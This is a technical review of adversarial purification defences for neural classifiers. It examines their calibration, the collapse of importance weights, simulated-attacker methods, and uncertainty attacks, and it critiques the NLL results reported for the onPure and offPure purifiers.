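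Randomised smoothing is a limiting case of the model in which the defender uses a single best estimate of θ and φ, treats every possible clean input as equally probable, and assumes a Gaussian channel with standard deviation σ. A Gaussian density is symmetric in x and x′, so the distribution of x given x′ is a Gaussian centred on x′, and the prediction becomes the average of p(y | x, θ) over noisy copies of x′. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues count votes for classes instead of averaging probabilities, but the two are the same for a classifier that always gives one class a probability of 1. In onPure and offPure, the stored training inputs draw the candidates for x towards realistic images. Randomised smoothing has nothing that does this, because it treats television static as just as probable as a photograph.

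### The cost of storing the training data

Both formulas need training inputs at prediction time. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and about 47 million pixel values. A set of 1.28 million colour photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, roughly the size of ImageNet, has about 190 billion.

To save memory, Arce and colleagues use a random subset, by default 100 training inputs and five parameter samples, which gives 500 pairs for each prediction. In their measurements, onPure took 2,470 milliseconds per MNIST image, about 1,500 times as long as ordinary prediction, which took 1.60. On a regression task that predicts wine quality from chemical properties, onPure took 3.39 milliseconds and ordinary prediction took 0.63.

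Much of the computation for images may be avoidable when x′ arrives, because neither the network's predictions for the training inputs nor the simulated attacks on those inputs depend on x′. A defender who used the same subset for every prediction, instead of drawing a new one each time, could calculate both in advance and would then have only 500 distances left to compute. The subset also limits how well the defender can purify the input, since 100 digits include only about ten of each kind, and possibly none of them looks much like the clean input.

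A one-step attack with Gaussian noise has a simple density, but many realistic attacks do not. PGD often begins at a random point, so the defender would have to average the density over all possible starting points, running the full attack from each one. If the defender can run the attack program but not analyse it, there may be no formula for the density. The defender can then generate examples of x′ from any x but cannot compute the weights that onPure and offPure require.

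### Weights that collapse onto one training input

Even with a known density, averaging over training inputs can fail in high dimensions. Suppose that an MNIST image x′ lies at an ℓ2 distance of 6.0 from the nearest training image and 6.2 from the next. With a Gaussian channel, the ratio of their weights is

exp( (6.2² − 6.0²) / 2σ² ) = exp( 1.22 / σ² )

For σ = 0.1, the nearest image has about 10⁵³ times the weight of the second nearest, although it is only 3% closer. The ratio falls to about 130 for σ = 0.5 and 3.4 for σ = 1. Neither of these larger values realistically describes a small attack, because on a 784-pixel image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 14, seven times Arce and colleagues' budget of 2.0.

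The reason is that the log density adds up a contribution from every coordinate. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017), a review of methods that track a changing system with weighted samples, gives a rough formula for the result. If the log densities of N candidates have a standard deviation of s, the largest weight exceeds the second largest by a factor of around exp(s / √(2 ln N)). The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of dimensions d. If each coordinate adds an independent contribution with variance 1, then s = √d, and the formula gives these ratios:

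| Dimensions | Candidates | Largest weight relative to the second largest |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the wine data) | 100 | 3 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 60,000 | 390 |

Storing all of MNIST instead of 100 digits therefore reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. In 784 dimensions, bringing the ratio down to about 3 would take roughly 10¹⁴¹ candidates.

These figures are only illustrative, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), the number of samples needed grows exponentially with an intrinsic dimension, which may be lower than the number of coordinates. But the weights also collapse in problems much smaller than MNIST. In a simulation in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021), two samples held almost all of the weight in 100 or more dimensions, regardless of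 the number of samples. In a simulation in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025), one of 1,000 samples held over 40% of the weight.

When a purifier's weights collapse onto a single training image, p̂_s becomes θ_s's prediction for that image. Averaging over possible clean inputs is then the same as ordinary purification, with that stored image as x̂.

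onPure can also collapse onto a single parameter sample. If the log densities of the best-matching training images are −300 under one sample and −310 under another, the first sample gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second. onPure then returns one network's prediction for one training image, so a mistake by that network goes uncorrected. offPure still averages over all the networks, which preserves any disagreement between them, though it includes networks under which x′ is very improbable.

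*Importance Sampling* (2015) lists tempering as a partial remedy. In its simplest form, tempering raises every density to a power between 0 and 1 to make the weights more equal. For a Gaussian channel, a power of 0.01 is equivalent to increasing σ from 0.1 to 1. This prevents the collapse in the MNIST example, but the weights then correspond to a much noisier channel than the one the defender assumes.

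### Simulating the attacker instead

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, which the journal *Statistical Science* published in 2024, had already proposed a method that does not evaluate the channel's density. They simulate attacks and keep the clean inputs that lead to something like x′. In their malware example, an attacker disguises a malicious program so that a classifier accepts it as benign. The defender repeats four steps:

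1. Draw a clean input x from a model of the data, and draw its class from the classifier's probabilities for x.
2. If the class is benign, leave x unchanged, because the attacker has no reason to disguise it.
3. If the class is malicious, draw a possible set of goals and beliefs for the attacker, and find the change to x that would serve those goals best.
4. Keep x if the simulated result matches x′, and discard it otherwise.

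The probability of drawing x and then keeping it is proportional to p(x) · p(x′ | x), so by Bayes' rule the kept inputs are samples from p(x | x′). The defender averages the classifier's predictions over them.

Exact matches are rare when inputs have many features. Gallego and colleagues therefore use approximate Bayesian computation, keeping x if the simulated result is within a chosen tolerance of x′. They compare only a few summary statistics, which are features that should contain most of the relevant information. A smaller tolerance gives a better approximation but requires more simulations.

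The third step comes from adversarial risk analysis, which treats the attacker as a decision-maker facing uncertainty. The defender does not know how much the attacker would gain from each mistake or what the attacker believes about the classifier, so the simulation draws both from probability distributions. *Adversarial classification* (2018) had used the same approach for a narrower set of models with only two classes. If the defender knew the attacker's preferences and beliefs exactly, every possible attack would have a probability of 0 or 1, but uncertainty about them gives probabilities in between.

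Gallego and colleagues tested the method on programs described by 76 yes-or-no features, which a classifier had to label as trojan, adware, virus or benign. The attacker could change one feature. With 12 features as summary statistics and a tolerance of 1, the results were:

| Input and defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean programs, no defence | 68% |
| Attacked programs, no defence | 52% |
| Attacked programs, average over all programs one feature away | 52% |
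| Attacked programs, simulated attacker | 66% |

Simulation recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With a tolerance of 2, five accepted samples were enough to beat the undefended classifier. Gallego and colleagues conclude that a defence has to model the attacker's behaviour, because averaging over nearby programs did not help.

The test favoured the simulation in two ways. The defender's distributions for the attacker's preferences and beliefs were centred on the true values with a small variance, so the assumed attacker closely resembled the real one. The attacker also expected the classifier to average its predictions over programs one feature away, and chose each change to mislead that average. This was almost an adaptive attack on the simpler defence, but the attacker did not anticipate the simulation. A fairer comparison would include an attacker who anticipated the simulation and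 a defender who was wrong about the attacker's preferences and beliefs.

The simulated attacker responds to the classifier's overall probabilities, not to an individual parameter sample. The channel therefore doesn't depend on θ, so reweighting the parameter samples, as onPure does, would change nothing.

The method needs many simulations, which limits where it can be used. Twelve yes-or-no summary features have 4,096 possible patterns, 13 of which differ from the pattern of x′ in at most one feature. If all patterns were equally common, the defender would keep about one simulation in 315. For a black-and-white image with 784 pixels and no summary statistics, the corresponding chance of keeping a simulation is around 10⁻²³³. Real images are far from evenly spread, but Gallego and colleagues still consider the method infeasible for images. They instead simulate attacks on images during training,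 which requires samples only from p(x′ | x).

Arce and colleagues suggest neural methods for likelihood-free inference as a more promising route, but do not try them. A defender could train a network on simulated pairs of clean and attacked inputs to produce a distribution over x for any x′, without searching stored data at prediction time. The early denoisers already did part of this, since a network that minimises squared error on such pairs learns to estimate the average clean input given x′ without computing the channel's density. It provides only the average, so the classifier would still treat a single restored image as certain.

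## Why can a purified prediction be accurate but badly calibrated?

Researchers usually judge purifiers by accuracy alone. Apart from the paper by Arce and colleagues, no published study appears to report ECE, Brier score or NLL for purified predictions, so the explanations below rest mostly on argument and on measurements of other quantities, such as accuracy.

The closest measurements concern accidental damage to images. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) for an adapter that repairs the effects of image corruption at test time. On average, its best versions had a lower ECE than the earlier methods in the comparison. So repair need not harm calibration, but unlike adversarial perturbations, these corruptions were not designed to mislead the classifier.

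### One restored image hides the alternatives

Suppose an attacked digit is 60% likely to have been a 4 and 40% likely to have been a 9. A purifier restores it as a clean 4, and the classifier labels it a 4 with 99% confidence. That confidence is reasonable for the image the classifier received, which is clearly a 4, but the purifier had already discarded the 40% chance that the original was a 9.

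This table shows the results over many such digits for a classifier that assigns 99% probability to the digit it is shown and 1% to the other.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more probable digit | 60% | 99% | 1.85 |
| One digit drawn at random, 60% of the time a 4 | 52% | 99% | 2.22 |
| Both digits, with predictions averaged 60:40 | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |

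The first and last methods are equally accurate, but the first has a higher NLL than giving each digit 50%, which scores 0.69.

As in the first row, many test-time optimisers give the classifier a single purified image. Wesego and Rooshenas describe such methods as maximum a posteriori estimation, a search for the most probable clean image. Their 2025 method, AAOpt, adds a learned model of how attacks alter images, which can improve the choice of image, but the classifier still receives only one.

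Diffusion purifiers are closer to the second row. *NADD* (2026) uses data in two clusters, around −1 and 1, to illustrate the problem. Noise can move a value so far from its own cluster that denoising moves it into the other one. If the clusters are narrow and equally common, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a noised value of 0.2 has a 60% chance of having started near 1. Denoising moves it into one cluster or the other, and either result looks like ordinary clean data.

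This cause follows from the rules of probability. Its practical importance depends on how often attacked images are this ambiguous, which is still unmeasured.

### Confidence fitted to different images

Training fits a classifier's confidence to its training images, and purified images can look quite different from those. Chen and Lu found that ScoreOpt-N, one version of the ScoreOpt purifier, changed unattacked ImageNet photographs by the equivalent of about 40 brightness levels, compared with about 14 for DiffPure. They measured accuracy but not confidence.

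The mismatch could shift confidence in either direction. A purifier that smooths away detail may make the classifier less certain, while one that replaces an odd photograph with a more typical one may make it more certain. Chen and Lu also point out that developers tune purifiers on validation accuracy, which can hide a loss of image quality. Tuning this way would also hide a shift in confidence that left the top class unchanged.

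Hoang and colleagues train the classifier on both purified and ordinary images, which should reduce the mismatch. The defender then has to retrain the classifier whenever the purifier changes.

### Purifiers that raise confidence on purpose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, make the classifier's confidence part of the purifier's goal. Their method, COUP (Classifier-cOnfidence gUided Purification), skips DiffPure's initial noise and runs only the denoising steps, which it steers towards higher values of

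log p(x) + λ · log maxᵧ p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term. The second term is the log of the classifier's current highest class probability, weighted by λ.

Zhang and colleagues argue that denoising gradually destroys information that the classifier needs, so an image can drift across the boundary between two classes. If the classes overlap, the most probable images may lie on that boundary, and raising p(x) alone pulls other images towards it. In their example, the two classes are normally distributed with means of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the combined density peaks at 0, on the boundary. They simulated purifying a point that started at 0.2, with 100,000 runs for each setting. Guidance made the point less likely to cross the boundary, provided that the classifier was reasonably accurate.

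The same example shows how purification harms calibration. A point at x belongs to the upper class with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 55% at 0.2. The simulation counts staying on the upper side as a success, although 45% of points at 0.2 belong to the lower class. If the search continued to the peak of the objective, it would stop at 0.5 for λ = 1 and at about 1.8 for λ = 10. The classifier's confidence would then be 62% or 86%, depending on the defender's choice of λ, while the correct probability would still be 55%.

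Like Alfarra and colleagues' purifier, the guidance term reinforces an error that the attack has already caused, although the diffusion term may still counteract this. Zhang and colleagues accept that λ should depend on how much the classifier can be trusted, and found λ = 1 gave the highest robust accuracy.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images, COUP reached 73.1% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure, a difference of about 12 images. Against ℓ2 attacks, COUP reached 83.1% and DiffPure 78.6%. The attacks used the adjoint gradients that Lee and Kim had found too weak against DiffPure, so both methods' scores are probably too high.

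Zhang and colleagues also examined 14 images on which unguided purification had failed. Without guidance, the average probability of the true class collapsed after about 90 steps. With guidance, it rose early and the classifier finally chose correctly. Guidance can therefore raise confidence in the correct class, but the sample includes only failures of the unguided method and doesn't show how confident the classifier was when COUP failed.

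Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, also design their purifier to make predictions confident. On three image data sets, they found that classifiers often misclassified attacked images even when predictive entropy was very low, and that stronger attacks tended to produce lower entropy. Their method, REAL, uses a self-supervised loss like SOAP's and changes the image in two stages. The first raises entropy, which is meant to disrupt the attack. The second is designed to lower entropy, so low entropy at the end is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

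Related evidence comes from test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model instead of the image. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), minimising entropy tends to make predictions overconfident, even on severely corrupted images. Whether COUP and REAL have the same effect on calibration remains to be measured.

### A different answer on each run

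*Keep It Real* (2025) notes that variation between a diffusion purifier's runs can cause errors on images the system otherwise classifies correctly. The confidence from a single run does not reflect that variation.

Averaging the predicted probabilities over several purification runs never gives a higher NLL than the average NLL of the separate runs, because −log p is convex. The same is true of the Brier score, but not of ECE. If single runs are already underconfident, averaging may lower the confidence further while raising the accuracy, which widens the gap between the two.

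An accurate average takes many runs. If each run of the purifier in the example restores a 4 with probability 60%, the average over ten runs is typically off from that 60% by about 15 percentage points, and the average over 100 runs by about five. At DiffPure's original speed, 100 runs on one CIFAR-10 image would take about 18 minutes.

Counting votes is a cruder alternative because it discards the classifier's uncertainty about each restored image. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes an earlier purifier that denoises an image several times and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. If ten votes all go to the same wrong class, the true class has a vote share of zero and the NLL is infinite.

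Averaging over runs helps less against a deliberate attack. If an attack that uses expectation over transformation (EOT) succeeds, most runs produce the same error, so the averaged prediction is wrong but still has high confidence.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker can also change a prediction's confidence without changing the predicted class. An over-confidence attack makes a doubtful prediction look certain, so the system accepts a case that a person should have checked. An under-confidence attack makes sound predictions look doubtful and can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, *Pattern Recognition*, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because an attacker has made patients' data look inconclusive.

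In 2021, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv proposed an attack that raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones without changing the predicted class. Their attack requires the true labels, unlike those of Ledda and colleagues, which run PGD towards a prediction that gives either the current class a probability of 1 or every class the same probability.

The over-confidence attack raises log maxᵧ p(y | x), which COUP's guidance term also raises. COUP might therefore resist an under-confidence attack, but it would add to the effect of an over-confidence attack.

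Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers on 8,000 images from each of two data sets. They used 150 PGD steps, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. To show the direction of miscalibration, they used a signed version of ECE, in which positive values mean that accuracy exceeds confidence. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their results follow this convention.)

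| Signed ECE | CIFAR-10, 15 models | ImageNet, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Under-confidence attack | −0.01 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| No attack | −0.01 to 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Over-confidence attack | −0.06 to 0.29 | −0.28 to 0.07 |

Without an attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident. Ledda and colleagues explain this with a two-class model. If the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the output by β, adversarial training favours an output of z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the output is 82% instead of 90%.

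Because of this initial underconfidence, the over-confidence attack brought the signed ECE closer to zero for 18 of the 23 models. An attack can thus improve measured calibration even when it raises confidence as the attacker intended. For the same reason, a purifier that raises confidence might improve the calibration of an adversarially trained classifier.

Robust accuracy was a poor guide to how far an attacker could move the entropy. Among the CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the average gap between the lowest and highest entropy that the attacks reached was smallest (0.34) for a model with 52.5% robust accuracy and largest (0.92) for one with 63.9%. The maximum possible entropy was 2.30. In the model with the largest gap, the attack also reversed the usual sign of an unfamiliar image, which is higher entropy. The chance that an image from an unknown class had higher entropy than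 one from a known class fell from 84% to 35%.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates without a special defence. Their direct comparison with an undefended model used image segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. The average entropy range was 2.64 for the undefended model and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The models also had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference. None of the tested systems included a purifier, so it is unknown how well purified predictions would withstand these attacks.

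### Does a Bayesian network notice the attack?

A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over many plausible parameter settings, as onPure and offPure do. If the settings gave different predictions for an attacked image, the system could set the image aside. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on networks without purifiers.

The evaluation mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, removed those with the most uncertain predictions in steps of 1%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all the steps. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, perfect detection scores 87.5%, random removal scores 50%, and removing all the clean images first scores 12.5%. The strongest attack used, PGD+, takes 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the uncertainty.

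The comparison covers four ways of fitting the parameter distribution. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most exact, but it is too slow for large networks. The other three are approximations that need less computation: Monte Carlo dropout (MCD), parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) and function-space variational inference (FSVI).

| Method | MNIST, ordinary PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
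|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% | Not tested |
| MCD | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| PSVI | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| FSVI | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Most of these scores are far below 50%, so the networks were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Ordinary PGD, which targets only accuracy, was often enough to cause this. HMC on MNIST still did better than random removal, although Feng and colleagues describe all four methods as failing. More exact inference may help, but HMC still failed on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

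Some earlier papers reported that Bayesian networks were naturally robust. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several of these claims and found errors that weakened the attacks, such as applying softmax (which turns class scores into probabilities) twice. After they corrected one test on MNIST, the robust accuracy of an HMC network fell from 97.0% to 2.2%.

These results show that averaging over parameter samples is not enough to make uncertainty reliable under attack. They do not apply directly to onPure and offPure, which predict from stored training images rather than the attacked image.

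### Recalibrating on purified images

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, is the simplest way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides all the class scores by a positive number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. The defender chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, but the top class stays the same whatever the value of T.

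The defender should choose T using purified images, because those are what the classifier receives. This could correct an average shift in confidence caused by the mismatch, but it couldn't restore uncertainty that the purifier has removed.

Suppose that half the images are ambiguous digits like the one above, which the classifier gets right 60% of the time, and half are clear digits, which it gets right 99% of the time. It reports 99% confidence for all of them. The best single temperature, about 3.4, lowers every confidence to 79.5%, which reduces ECE to zero and NLL from 0.95 to 0.51. Averaging over the possible digits would reduce NLL to 0.36, because it lowers confidence only for the ambiguous images.

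The right temperature also depends on what share of inputs an attacker has altered. Li and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 90.5% on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones. At those rates, overall accuracy would be 86% if attackers altered a tenth of the images and 68% if they altered half. A temperature chosen for one mixture would give the wrong average confidence for the other, unless the classifier's confidence fell by as much as its accuracy.

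Another approach is to account for confidence when training the denoiser. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) fine-tunes a denoiser through a fixed classifier, using the Brier score because it is less likely than the usual cross-entropy loss to push confidence too close to 1. With two classes, the two losses have similar gradients with respect to the scores when the true class has a probability of 60%. At 99%, the Brier score's gradient is about 25 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. The fine-tuning was meant to improve the robustness certificate, not calibration, so its effect on purified probabilities is still an open question.

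### Declining to predict

A system can also send doubtful inputs to a person. Temperature scaling does little to help choose which ones, because it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes, and usually changes the ranking only slightly when there are more. Disagreement between purification runs may be a better signal, since it can reveal alternatives that a single restored image does not show.

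The check should include the input before purification, because a successful purifier removes the evidence of an attack. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) describes such a check, a filter that tests each CIFAR-10 image with 1,000 noisy copies and passes it to the classifier only if randomised smoothing can certify the prediction. Nearly all unperturbed images passed, but an image with a wrong prediction can also pass if that prediction is stable across the noisy copies.

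Detection is unlikely to remove the need for purification. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr that anyone with a sufficiently good detector could build a robust classifier from it, although the classifier might be too slow to be practical. They conclude that claims of reliable detection need the same scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

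## Which is better calibrated, online or offline purification?

Arce and colleagues compared their two Bayesian purifiers on four data sets, and onPure had a lower NLL than offPure in every test. On the regression tasks in their main results, they describe onPure's calibration as reasonable and offPure's as severely flawed. But the published gap is larger than the two formulas allow. On one data set, offPure's NLL is almost exactly five times onPure's, and five is the default number of parameter samples. A mistake in how the code summed the scores could therefore explain much of the gap, and correcting it might reverse the ranking on some of the data.

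### Networks, purifiers and attacks

The four data sets are the MNIST digits and three regression tasks: predicting the quality of a wine, the energy efficiency of a building and the price of a house in California. For the digits, Arce and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers. For the regression tasks, they used a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. They fitted both with variational inference, which gives every weight its own normal distribution, and drew the parameter samples from these distributions.

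In both the original paper and its 2026 revision, the purifiers use five parameter samples and 100 training inputs by default. The paper describes several adversarial channels and refers readers to the code for the complete settings. Arce and colleagues presumably used a channel that simulates an attack, because the two purifiers coincide when the channel adds only plain noise.

They tested each system on clean inputs and against four attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0:

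- **PGD1** takes a single PGD step.
- **PGD** takes 50 steps.
- **ENT** raises the entropy of the prediction instead of the loss.
- **PGD+** takes 25 ordinary PGD steps followed by 25 entropy steps.

Feng and colleagues introduced PGD+, an attack whose second stage lowers the uncertainty of a wrong prediction. In the version that Arce and colleagues describe, the second stage raises entropy instead, which makes the wrong prediction less confident. Their main tests therefore include no attack designed specifically to produce confident mistakes. Ordinary PGD comes closest, since it lowers the probability of the true class.

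The tables give accuracy for the digits, root-mean-square error (RMSE) for the regression tasks, and NLL for both, but not ECE or the Brier score. Each figure is an average over three test sets.

### Results on handwritten digits

| Attack | Accuracy: no defence | onPure | offPure | NLL: no defence | onPure | offPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 89% | 87% | 0.12 | 3.46 | 10.18 |
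| PGD1 | 32% | 83% | 80% | 6.95 | 3.79 | 10.78 |
| PGD | 6% | 81% | 77% | 16.33 | 4.10 | 10.71 |
| PGD+ | 53% | 84% | 85% | 3.02 | 3.68 | 10.28 |
| ENT | 89% | 88% | 86% | 0.41 | 3.38 | 9.69 |

The two purifiers are about equally accurate. Their accuracies never differ by more than four points, and some of those differences are no larger than the variation between test sets. Their NLLs, however, differ by more than six in every row.

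Attacks barely change either purifier's NLL, which is nearly as high on clean images. PGD adds 0.64 to onPure's NLL and 0.53 to offPure's. The undefended network has a lower NLL than onPure on clean images and under the two attacks that raise entropy.

A purifier's value depends on what share of the inputs an attacker has changed. Against PGD, onPure gives higher overall accuracy than no defence once about 9% of images are attacked, but it gives lower overall NLL only once about 21% are attacked.

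Both purifiers have a higher NLL on clean images than a uniform guess over ten digits, which scores 2.30. Oversmoothing, Arce and colleagues' explanation for the loss of clean accuracy, cannot produce NLLs this high, because averaging over too many different candidates would blur the prediction towards equal probabilities.

Some of their mistakes must be extremely confident. When the top class is correct, it has a probability of at least 10%, so a correct prediction adds at most 2.30, and the rest must come from the mistakes. OnPure is wrong on 11% of clean images, and its average penalty on those must be at least 12.8, which corresponds to a probability of about three in a million for the true digit. For offPure, the average penalty would have to be at least 63, which corresponds to a probability below 10⁻²⁷.

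That is hard to believe, because the undefended network is wrong on 94% of images under PGD and its average penalty per mistake is at most 17.4. Both purifiers run the same kind of network on ordinary training digits, so there should be no reason for it to assign much lower probabilities to the other classes than the undefended network does.

Even if the published scores are right, they do not show which purifier has the lower ECE. If both were almost 100% confident in every prediction, their ECEs would nearly equal their error rates, 0.11 for onPure and 0.13 for offPure, however far apart their NLLs were. But offPure weights its five networks equally, so it may be less confident when they disagree, which could make its ECE lower than onPure's.

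### Results on regression tasks

| Data and attack | RMSE: no defence | onPure | offPure | NLL: no defence | onPure | offPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, none | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 6.69 |
| Wine, PGD | 15.19 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 149.05 | 1.35 | 7.04 |
| Energy, none | 2.32 | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.64 | 6.09 | 30.52 |
| Energy, PGD | 8.55 | 3.19 | 2.98 | 160.89 | 7.23 | 36.11 |
| California, none | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.15 | 2.11 | 9.73 |
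| California, PGD | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1.96 | 2.34 | 10.20 |

On Wine, PGD makes the undefended network's typical error larger than the entire 0-to-10 quality scale. The purifiers avoid this because they run the network only on stored wines. An attacker can change which wines receive the most weight, but can't push the prediction outside the range of the network's predictions for real wines.

Stable predictions can still be of little use. Wine scores in this data set have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so always predicting the average score would give an RMSE of about 0.9 (or 1.0 if Arce and colleagues standardised the scores). Both purifiers do worse than that, even on clean data. Always predicting the same normal distribution, with the right mean and spread, would give an NLL of about 1.28, or 1.42 on standardised scores. OnPure's NLLs of 1.25 on clean data and 1.35 under PGD are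 the best for either purifier on any data set, but a defender could do about as well by ignoring the wine's properties altogether, and no attack on those properties could affect that forecast.

OnPure does less well on the other two tasks. On clean Energy data its NLL is 6.09, compared with 0.64 for the undefended network, so calling this "reasonable" seems generous. OnPure would still lower the overall NLL if PGD attacks made up more than about 3% of inputs, because the undefended network's NLL is so high under attack.

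On California, purification brings almost no benefit. PGD raises the undefended network's RMSE only to 0.43, about the same as onPure's RMSE with or without an attack, and the undefended network has the lower NLL both without an attack and under PGD. OnPure's NLL is lower only under PGD+, at 2.75 compared with 4.96. Arce and colleagues describe onPure's calibration on this data set as a moderate problem.

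### How large could the gap be?

The formulas put a limit on how far offPure can fall behind. Let p̂ₛ be the probability that parameter sample s gives to the true outcome after purification, and let wₛ be the weight that onPure gives to that sample. The weights add up to 1, so none of them can exceed 1. Therefore

p_ON = Σ wₛ · p̂ₛ ≤ Σ p̂ₛ = S · p_OFF

where S is the number of parameter samples. Dividing by S and taking minus the logarithm gives

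−ln p_OFF ≤ −ln p_ON + ln S

OnPure does best when it puts all its weight on the sample that gives the true outcome the highest probability. OffPure always gives that sample a weight of 1/S, so the probability it gives the true outcome is at least 1/S of OnPure's. Arce and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their formulas. It holds for every input, and so for the average over a test set. It also holds for densities in regression, where changing the units of the outcome adds the same amount to both scores.

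With five samples, offPure's NLL can exceed onPure's by at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The published gap is larger than that in all 20 tests, and on clean data it would require far more samples:

| Data set, no attack | onPure NLL | offPure NLL | Gap | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.46 | 10.18 | 6.72 | At least 830 |
| Wine | 1.25 | 6.69 | 5.44 | At least 230 |
| Energy | 6.09 | 30.52 | 24.43 | At least 4 × 10¹⁰ |
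| California | 2.11 | 9.73 | 7.62 | At least 2,000 |

Reweighting five samples can lower the NLL by at most 1.61, but it can raise it without limit. Suppose one sample gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it one in a million. If onPure puts all its weight on the good sample, its NLL is 0.11 and offPure's is 1.71, which is the maximum gain. Now suppose four samples give the true class 0.9 and the fifth gives it one in a million. If a poorly chosen channel makes onPure put all its weight on the fifth, its NLL is 13.8, while offPure's is 0.33.

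A defender who doesn't trust the channel therefore has a reason to prefer offPure, although the published scores suggest the opposite. With five samples, its equal weights raise NLL by at most 1.61, whereas wrong weights can raise it without limit.

### A factor of five

On Energy, the published scores have a striking pattern:

| Attack on Energy data | onPure NLL | offPure NLL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
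| None | 6.09 | 30.52 | 5.01 |
| PGD1 | 7.41 | 36.98 | 4.99 |
| PGD | 7.23 | 36.11 | 4.99 |
| PGD+ | 7.97 | 39.66 | 4.98 |
| ENT | 7.28 | 36.32 | 4.99 |

The standard deviations of offPure's scores are also between 4.9 and 5.1 times those of onPure's. A simple mistake in calculating offPure's NLL would produce this pattern. The code should average the five probabilities p̂ₛ and then take the logarithm. If it instead adds up the five logarithms without dividing by five, the score comes out about five times too high. When the five samples make similar predictions, reweighting them changes little, so onPure's correctly calculated NLL would be about a fifth of offPure's inflated one.

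The ratio is between 5.2 and 5.4 on Wine and between 4.3 and 4.6 on California. On MNIST it is only 2.6 to 2.9, but the parameter samples may disagree more there, which would give reweighting a larger effect of its own.

Dividing offPure's scores by five gives a very different comparison:

| Data set | Clean: onPure | Clean: offPure ÷ 5 | PGD: onPure | PGD: offPure ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.46 | 2.04 | 4.10 | 2.14 |
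| Wine | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Energy | 6.09 | 6.10 | 7.23 | 7.22 |
| California | 2.11 | 1.95 | 2.34 | 2.04 |

All of the gaps now fall within the limit. OffPure would have the lower NLL on MNIST and California, onPure would have a slightly lower NLL on Wine, and the two would be equal on Energy. OffPure's NLL might be even lower, because the average of five separate penalties is never lower than the penalty for the averaged probability. Its mistakes on clean digits would no longer be implausibly confident, since an NLL of 2.04 and an error rate of 13% imply an average penalty of at most about 16 per mistake, similar to that of the undefended network under PGD.

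This diagnosis is a conjecture until someone confirms it in the code, and one detail doesn't quite fit. On Energy, the two purifiers' RMSEs differ by up to 7%, so their predictions were not identical, and one would expect the ratio of their NLLs to differ from five by more than half a percent.

Another possible explanation is that Arce and colleagues used different channels, noise levels or numbers of parameter samples for the two purifiers. The limit would then not apply, but the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of reweighting. Separate random choices of training inputs and parameter samples are a less likely cause. The limit holds for any particular set of choices, so it also holds for the expected scores if both purifiers use the same sampling procedure. Chance could push the scores past the limit in one test, but is unlikely to do so by this much in all 20.

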